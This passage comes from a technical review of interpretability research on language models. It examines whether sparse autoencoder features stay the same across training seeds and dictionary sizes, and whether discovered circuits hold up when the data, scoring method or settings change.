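An untrained network is a useful control because it hasn't learned anything for an SAE to find. Heap et al. trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which breaks the link between the text and the activations.

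They then scored automatic explanations of 100 features from each SAE, using a method similar to Paulo and Belrose's. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. Only the control with changing token vectors scored close to chance.

A random network scrambles each token's vector, but its weights are fixed, so its activations still carry information about which token came in. An SAE can turn this information into features that are easy to explain. Heap et al. found that features from random networks tended to be active on just one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap et al. don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned.

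Reappearance across seeds separates the two cases much better. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability collapsed for a random GPT-2, and this result held across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain why features from a random network vary so much. The reason may be that each SAE had only 16,384 features for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 different tokens, so it had to group some tokens and ignore others. A random network has learned nothing about which tokens belong together, so many groupings would be equally good.

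### Predicting stability from one SAE run

Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether a single SAE run contains enough information to identify them. For each feature, they measured how often it is active, how strongly it activates, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the size of its encoder weights, and its encoder offset. They also measured crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

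A simple classifier combined the six statistics into a score. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it scored the stable one higher 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5). Crowding alone reached 0.82, while activation frequency alone reached only 0.61.

A classifier trained on features from Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 160M as one trained on Pythia 160M's own features. It also scored 0.77 on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics. Researchers would still need several seeds to label the first set of features. They would also need SAEs with similar amounts of training, because a classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.70 on SAEs trained on a billion.

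Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues expected. They had reasoned that every SAE would have to learn an isolated direction, while features in a crowded region could rotate. The plane example uses the same reasoning, so the result is a problem for the simplest version of the subspace explanation.

Lim and colleagues' check of the matches showed that matched features tend to be active on the same tokens. The agreement was closest where crowding was greatest, with a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This counts against the possibility that crowded features only look stable, in which case the subspace explanation could still be right. In a crowded region, a second SAE is likely to have some feature within 46° of the original even if it is a different feature, but the two should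 then be active on different tokens.

The crowded features therefore seem to be the same features in each SAE. The isolated features that Lim and colleagues found to be unstable could still be alternative descriptions of one region, because features can share a subspace of several hundred dimensions without being close neighbours. They did not test this possibility.

### Tying features to real activations

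Training SAEs with the same seed every time would make them agree perfectly without improving their features. Any method that raises stability therefore needs a separate test of whether it also improves the features, and the proposed remedies differ most on this point.

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over every activation would be impractical, so the method first summarises the data as 32,000 cluster centres, and the SAE learns how to weight those. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from its average.

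They tested this on vision models. On one of them, DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.93 with the relaxed version and 0.54 with a TopK SAE. The relaxed version's reconstruction was almost as accurate, explaining 89.3% of the variance against 89.5% for TopK.

Part of the agreement may come from a shared starting point. The cluster centres stay fixed during training, and in the published pseudocode each dictionary begins as a copy of some of them, so SAEs that use the same centres start with identical decoder directions even when their seeds differ. Computing new centres for each seed would be a stricter test.

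Fel and colleagues checked whether the features were better as well as more stable. In one test on image classifiers, they looked for the SAE feature closest to the direction the classifier uses for each class. With the largest dictionaries, the average cosine similarity between a ResNet's class directions and their closest features rose from 0.31 for TopK to 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. This comparison may favour the archetypal method, because the direction for a class tends to point towards the average activation of that class, and the method builds its features from cluster centres, which are also averages.

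The other test used images made of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately the best single feature detected each object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the archetypal features. The 81% is weaker than it looks, because with a set of 20 objects, a feature that was never active would be right 80% of the time. The archetypal features did clearly better, which suggests that the method does more than force agreement.

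It is less clear whether this carries over to language models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

### Putting features in order

Wang and colleagues try to remove the choice between equivalent dictionaries by training an ordered SAE. It has to reconstruct activations from only the first few features in its list, and the number it can use varies during training. The first feature takes part in every reconstruction and the last in very few, so reconstruction is best when the most useful features come first.

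If the activations in a plane spread further along one axis than the other, the first feature does best along the longer axis, so the features are no longer free to rotate. If the spread is perfectly even, all directions are equally good and the features can still rotate.

Wang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss gives the true features, ordered by how often they occur. The proof requires that each activation combines at most *m* true features and that any 2*m* true features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If *m* is 2 or more, three features in a plane break this condition, because one of them is a weighted sum of the other two. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of shared subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues describe. It also doesn't show that training will reach the lowest loss.

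In the synthetic data with 100 known features, ordering raised agreement between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66 and agreement with the known features from 0.48 to 0.81. It improved correctness more than consistency, as a good remedy should. In another synthetic test, however, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as other designs and reconstructed the data less accurately.

Results on real models were mixed. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma-2 2B and compared them with Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that orders features only in a few large groups. The earliest features in the ordered SAEs were more stable, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 features and the first 2,048. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs were less stable and had slightly worse reconstruction. Ordered SAEs may suit researchers who only need the most important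 features.

### Changing the penalty

Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions where the activations vary little and errors add little to the usual loss. Gerasimov and colleagues gave errors in those directions more weight. This reduced the share of unstable features, but the SAEs explained substantially less of the variance.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant, to the loss. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss does little to maintain the weights of a feature that is seldom in the top *k*, so the penalty can shrink them to nearly zero.

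With the penalty, the share of live features on Pythia 70M that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at *k* = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still alive, so roughly 600 were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did. The starting percentage was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% shared between two SAEs by a similar rule, though on a larger model.

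The paper tested the features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text and checking whether the text changes as the explanation predicts. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. Both rates count only features with a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. Counting the unexplained features as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%, hardly better than without it.

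The paper suggests that most of the benefit may come from choosing a smaller dictionary automatically. Training an SAE of that size without the penalty would test this, but the paper leaves that to future work. Until then, there is little evidence that the penalty produces better features than a smaller dictionary would.

### Combining several SAEs

Researchers can also accept that each SAE run is unreliable and combine several, much as brain-imaging researchers average repeated scans. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Gadgil and colleagues on such ensembles. The simplest version puts the features of independently trained SAEs into one large dictionary. Ten SAEs take ten times as much compute to train and produce ten times as many features, including all the unstable ones.

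Another approach, Mutual Feature Regularization (Marks et al., 2024), trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. This may discourage accidental features, but because the training rewards agreement between the SAEs, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that a feature is real.

Gerasimov and colleagues train the SAEs independently and select features afterwards. They pool the features from several seeds, remove near-duplicates, and build a new SAE of the original size from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. They then train it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

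The features were selected for stability, so their high stability is expected and the other tests are more informative. An SAE built from the least stable features reconstructed the activations worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. This confirms that the stable features are more useful for reconstruction. On four standard benchmarks, however, the pooled SAE was not clearly better than an ordinary one.

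| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature can identify a given concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanation | Whether explanations predict when features are active | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features removes an unwanted association | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a class's features leaves other classes alone | 0.107 | 0.090 |

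The brief training also made some of the selected features less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction, so removing all of them would probably make reconstruction worse.

Pooling requires training several SAEs, but the share of unstable features falls quickly with the first few. Pooling's main limitation is that it can only choose among features that ordinary SAEs already find. If SAEs trained from many different seeds make the same mistake, as happened in the synthetic data with 100 known features, pooling will treat that mistake as one of the most reliable features.

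## Does a larger dictionary find the same features?

The seed experiments compared SAEs with the same number of features. Researchers choose that number, and have used anything from under a thousand to millions. If SAEs find a fixed list of things that a model represents, a larger dictionary should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one had no room for.

Larger dictionaries contain new features, but some of the old ones also change. Several narrower features may replace a single old one, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In one of their examples, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

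Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the tokens that start with either can use both features. The same paper was the first to describe feature absorption, a more troublesome change in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one.

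### How a general feature gets holes

Suppose an SAE has a feature for "starts with L" and another for "lion". On the token "lion", the model's activations contain both directions, and the SAE could reconstruct them by activating both features. But the decoder vector of the "lion" feature could also include the "starts with L" direction. The "lion" feature could then reconstruct both directions by itself, leaving the "starts with L" feature inactive on that token.

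The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active feature. In a TopK SAE, this frees a slot for another feature. With an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), assuming that the two directions are at right angles and every decoder vector has length 1. Someone who reads the passages where "starts with L" is active will see only L-words and have no reason to suspect that "lion" is missing.

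Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an SAE from Gemma Scope. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature usually does. When they set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of that feature, zeroing the rest had no significant effect. So the model was using first-letter information that the SAE had included in the "short" feature.

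Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four features on synthetic data made from exactly four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, and the researchers prove that absorption lowers the loss in this case. Better training can't fix this, because the correct features don't give the lowest loss.

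Absorption turned up in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. These tests all used first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of example, from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature.

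### Small dictionaries mix features together

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, a problem described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the missing feature into the one it has.

Suppose a general feature is present on 40% of tokens, and a narrower one occurs only with it, on a quarter of those tokens. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If an SAE's only feature points exactly along the general direction, it misses the narrower one completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the feature about 17° towards the narrower direction reduces the error to 0.07 but makes the feature a blend of the two concepts.

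To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. They compared the result with a copy that had the same extra training but no new features. The old features had shifted along the directions of the new ones more than chance would explain, as expected if they had previously contained a bit of each new one. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. A feature can therefore have a clear counterpart in a larger dictionary and still point in a somewhat different direction.

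### Moving features from one SAE to another

A canonical list of features would be unique and complete, and its features could not be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested completeness by "stitching", which means adding a feature from a large SAE to a small one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicates it.

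Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features from the larger SAE usually reduced the error if their cosine similarity with every feature in the small SAE was below 0.7, so the researchers count these as new. They count the others as redundant and swap them in for the similar features in the small SAE.

One study compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Of the larger SAE's features, 657 (43%) were new, and adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower, so the new features account for about half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing old features with the larger SAE's versions. The other 879 features in the larger SAE had counterparts among the smaller SAE's 768, so at least some of them must share a counterpart, as one would expect from feature splitting.

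One of the new features was active on the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity much above 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE seems to have missed this feature, because its error rose about twice as much as the larger one's on text where the feature was active.

When two SAEs were the same size, only about 6% of the features in one were new to the other, so most of the 43% is due to dictionary size. But the share of new features also depends on the cosine threshold. In Gemma-2 2B, features with a cosine above about 0.4 were no longer helpful, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count some features as new even though the smaller SAE already had their information.

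Leask and colleagues also found no size at which the dictionary seemed complete. They doubled it seven times, up to 98,304 features, and the error fell every time, by 18% for the first doubling and 6% for the last.

### Breaking features into parts

Larger dictionaries can also contain features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might have six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and use a single feature for the same square. Training for sparsity favours the nine, even though they contain no new information.

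Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304. The meta-SAE used about four of its features to rebuild each direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E.

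To check whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out that feature from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When they replaced the parts with the most similar features from such an SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

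This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries have something in common with several simpler features, but weaker evidence that they are made of those simpler features. For example, the parts of a feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities, which seem more like an association than a component.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on Gemma-2 2B with 65,536 features. Five nested sets of features each reconstruct the activations on their own: the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors from all five reconstructions.

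This discourages absorption because the smallest dictionary has little room for a feature as specific as "lion". If "starts with L" were inactive on "lion", the smallest dictionary would lose the information about the letter, and its error would rise. The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, each averaging 40 active features per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
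| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately and take about 50% longer to train. But as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, their results held steady or improved on almost every test, while those of other designs often got worse. They showed no clear advantage on models trained to play board games, where researchers can check the features against the known state of the board.

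In another experiment, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Nesting therefore seems to reduce the number of combined features. But 42% is still high for a design meant to discourage such features, so a meta-SAE may explain a good part of the variance even when features aren't combinations.

Nesting also brings back hedging, because the inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues found that changing how much each level counts in the loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging, but some of both remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

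### Concepts without natural boundaries

Some concepts, such as temperature and colour, vary continuously rather than being separate items like "lion" and "starts with L". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents several continuous concepts as curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving the activations smoothly from the point for Wednesday to the one for Thursday also changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

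An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features whose relative strengths give the position along it, or with many features that are each active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama did a mixture of the two, and used many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Some of the year features were active in a particular decade, and others were active on years ending in a particular digit.

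A curve can be cut into any number of pieces. An SAE might cover a century with ten features for decades or a hundred for single years, and neither would be the correct number. This would explain why features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, but it is an inference, because Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionary at 512 features in their controlled experiment on synthetic curves and surfaces and varied how many could be active.

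Their results also make counterparts harder to find. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, how often features were active together showed which ones shared a concept, but the cosines between their decoder vectors did not. Some of the 657 new features in GPT-2 may therefore cover another part of a concept that the smaller SAE already partly represented.

### No correct list, or one hierarchy?

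These results may mean that there is no single correct list of features. If so, the features should keep changing with dictionary size and seed even after training methods improve, and dictionaries with different features should describe the model about equally well. The results may instead mean that the features form a hierarchy, which small dictionaries capture coarsely and large ones in detail. In that case, every narrow feature should belong under a broad one, and an SAE designed to keep all the levels should find the same broad features whatever its size or seed.

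Disagreement between dictionaries does not settle whether a correct list of features exists. The synthetic data in the absorption experiment had a correct list of four features, but the SAE still got it wrong because a different answer had a lower loss. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list, but they are uncertain whether such a list exists.

The best evidence for a hierarchy is that a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features can keep a single, nearly complete feature for each first letter. But this test was bound to favor a hierarchy, because every instance of "lion" is by definition a word that starts with L.

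A strict hierarchy, in which each narrow feature has one parent, is probably wrong. Leask and colleagues found features in larger SAEs that resembled several features in a smaller one. When Bussmann and colleagues drew their features as a tree, they had to assign some to the most similar of several possible parents. A looser hierarchy with overlapping categories would allow a feature to have more than one parent, just as Einstein can be both a scientist and a German. But there are far more possible combinations of categories than features, so even a large SAE can include only some of them.

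The hierarchy reading also doesn't easily explain differences between seeds. Two SAEs of the same size should show about the same level of detail, yet Paulo and Belrose found that many features changed with the seed, especially in larger dictionaries. This would follow from the other reading, at least where several sets of features describe the same region equally well, and Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such regions.

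A hierarchy therefore seems plausible for concepts with clear boundaries, such as spelling, but for continuous concepts any list of features is partly a matter of choice. A stronger test would be to train nested SAEs of several sizes from several seeds and check whether their broad features agree. They might, since the earliest features in Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs were more stable across seeds than those of other designs.

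Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single features to detect known properties of text, such as language or sentiment, the best size varied between datasets. If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, it also makes sense to check both smaller and larger ones before concluding that the model doesn't represent the concept.

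## Do circuits change when the data or the analysis settings change?

Even in one unchanged language model, researchers can find a different circuit when they use different example sentences, score the connections differently or change the cut-off. They can find circuits without training an SAE, so the seed of an SAE run need not affect the result.

### From scores to a circuit

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Researchers average patching effects over a sample of inputs, but want a circuit that holds for every input that calls for the behaviour. Different samples may therefore give different circuits, just as two polls of the same voters may give different results.

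The scores vary from input to input even when researchers calculate them exactly. Méloux and colleagues did this for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that a score's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. When they instead estimated the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), a widely used gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

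Averaging reduces this variation. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the standard error is about 5% of the mean for a typical exact score and 10% or more for many EAP scores. EAP therefore needs about four times as many inputs for the same precision, but it is still much faster. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so exact scoring takes about 65,000 passes through the model per input, while EAP takes three (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). However, extra inputs can't correct a systematic error in EAP's approximation.

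The cut-off can then turn small differences in the averages into different circuits. In the made-up example below, a researcher scores five connections on two samples of sentences.

| Connection | Average in sample 1 | Average in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With a cut-off of 0.50, sample 1 gives a circuit of connections A, B and C, while sample 2 gives A, C and D. No average moved by more than 0.04, and the two columns correlate above 0.99. Yet the circuits share two of the four connections found in either one, a Jaccard overlap of 0.50.

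Jaccard overlap can be lower than the share of connections that two circuits have in common. Two circuits of 100 connections with 70 in common have an overlap of only 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of *J* share 2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*) of their connections, so an overlap of 0.80 means that they share 89%.

The effect of the cut-off depends on how the scores are distributed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) behind induction, a copying behaviour in which a model that has seen token A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Xu scored each head by how much more attention it gave to the earlier B than it would if its attention were spread evenly.

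In Pythia 1B, a cut-off of 50 times gave a circuit of 3 heads, 30 times gave 6, and 10 times gave 11. Removing the 3 heads eliminated 94% of the model's accuracy on the task, so the other heads added little, but there was no obvious point at which to stop adding heads. In OLMoE, cut-offs of 30 and 50 times gave the same four heads.

### A hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues tested the whole procedure on subject-verb agreement and two other standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it should complete a phrase like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with two digits that make the second year later than the first.

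They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They computed scores with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. For each model and task, they compared the circuits from 100 bootstrap resamples of the dataset. They also made new datasets with a sentence generator, and reworded the prompts for IOI and Greater-Than (the agreement prompts were too simple to reword). Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

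| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, reworded | Circuit error, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
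| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

An average overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before researchers call it stable. Only the GPT-2 small circuit for the agreement task met that standard.

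The instability is most worrying for the Llama models on Greater-Than, where the circuits matched the full model's answers on about 79% of inputs, but two circuits typically shared only 50% to 60% of their connections. The Llama results for IOI are harder to interpret. Those circuits had an error of 0.66 or more, meaning they gave a different answer from the full model on most inputs, and it is unsurprising that poor explanations vary. Because the larger models had worse circuits on IOI and agreement, it is also hard to tell whether circuits are less stable in larger models, as Méloux and colleagues suggest.

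Average circuit error was 0.440 for resampling, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for rewording. The rewording average excludes the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits did worst. On the five task-model combinations that all three tests cover, the average errors were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, and the average overlaps were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order.

Resampling gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because two resamples of a dataset should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size from the same source. For Llama on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 with resampling and 0.15 with newly generated datasets, a difference far too large to be sampling noise. The original and generated datasets probably differed in size or content, so the gap between the tests doesn't show that circuits are robust to rewording but sensitive to sampling.

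### Same sentences, different settings

Analysis settings can change a circuit even if the sentences stay the same. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They varied how they estimated scores, how they combined them across inputs, and which value replaced a connection's own value during patching. They compared each of the seven circuits with the median one.

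On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 connections, and the other six circuits' overlap with it ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. The circuit with the lowest overlap had 10 connections, three of which were also in the median circuit. Its size explains part of the low overlap, since a circuit of 10 connections can't overlap with one of 28 by more than 0.36. The settings mattered less on the agreement task, where overlaps ranged from 0.53 to 0.96.

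Circuit error is little help in choosing between the settings. Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Five of the seven IOI circuits had an error of 0.69, although those five ranged from 3 to 12 connections. Since the 12-connection circuit did no better than the 3-connection one, it may not explain much either.

Méloux and colleagues also tried adding random noise to GPT-2 small's representation of the input tokens instead of using a corrupted sentence. They tested nine noise strengths between 0.01 and 5, and the circuits varied most at about 0.2. Some of this variation is not measurement error, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

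Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of important connections that persists while minor ones change. When they varied many settings at once on the Greater-Than task and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared. About half of those were in fewer than 10% of the circuits, while a handful were in more than 80%. A measure weighted by importance could help show whether these frequent connections also contribute most to the model's performance on the task.

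### Better scores and separate wordings

Wu and colleagues replied that two of the causes are easier to identify than the overall instability suggests. They are the way EAP-IG estimates scores and the practice of averaging over differently worded prompts.

EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted sentence to the clean one in small steps. It multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average gradient across those steps. The result can be wrong if the activation changes mostly at a point where it has no effect on the output.

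Suppose the activation rises in two steps. In the first, it rises by 3, but the gradient is 0, so the output doesn't change. In the second, it rises by 1 and the gradient is 2. The connection's true effect on the output is (3 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 4, twice the true effect.

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that same step, which gives the correct answer of 2. They prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output. EAP-IG can get the order wrong. Real language models combine their components in more complicated ways, so the proof supports CEAP but doesn't guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

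Wu and colleagues tested stability by drawing four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 for each of the same three tasks, then running CEAP and EAP-IG on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. This suggests that some of the instability comes from the scoring and that better methods can remove it. But each comparison uses only four datasets, and they tested no Llama models, for which Méloux and colleagues found the lowest overlaps.

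Wu and colleagues kept sentence templates separate in that test because different templates used different circuits. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement examples in GPT-2 small and compared every pair. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks and in Pythia 160M.

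Averaging scores over several templates makes the circuit depend on how often each template appears. Suppose a connection has a score of 1 on one template and 0 on another. Its average is then the share of examples that use the first template. If a researcher samples 100 examples from an even mixture, that share will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.50, all the connections specific to one template would enter or leave the circuit together. This could explain why Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several clusters of overlaps for GPT-2 small, although they point out that a few borderline connections could have the same effect.

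The high overlap between circuits from reworded datasets is consistent with this. If the datasets contain similar mixtures of templates, their averages can agree closely even though the model handles the templates differently.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can have any number of templates. In one example, patching a circuit made the model favour plural verbs on one sentence and singular verbs on another. However, many templates may share the same circuit. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates formed only two groups, and if most new templates fall into existing groups, a few circuits could cover a task fairly well.

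Training models so that most of their weights are zero did not solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore mean only that a network with few connections has to reuse its parts.

Wu and colleagues think that another kind of variation, in a circuit's scores from one example to the next, is mostly harmless. Researchers often score a circuit by dividing its effect on the output by the full model's effect, which can give absurd results on single examples. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit looks 21 times as strong as the model. If the effects are 0.80 and 1.00, the ratio is only 1.25, although the gap is 0.20 in both cases. The worst scores in their data mostly came from examples where the full model's effect was close to zero.

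### Circuits for other versions of a task

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model is given text stating that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to output what box D contains. Faithfulness is 1 when a circuit has the same effect as the full model and 0 when it does no better than an empty circuit.

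| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separate circuits for addition and entity binding were nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixture of the two tasks gave a single circuit that did well on both. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher could not have told from the faithfulness scores that the dataset was a mixture.

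Rai and colleagues then checked whether the same thing happens within a task. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in an IOI sentence or making the sentence passive. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than measurement noise.

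| Result for the two circuits | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other variant. Any shortfall beyond the noise counts as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The results also depended on the task. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions, but only three of the 21 IOI pairs did.

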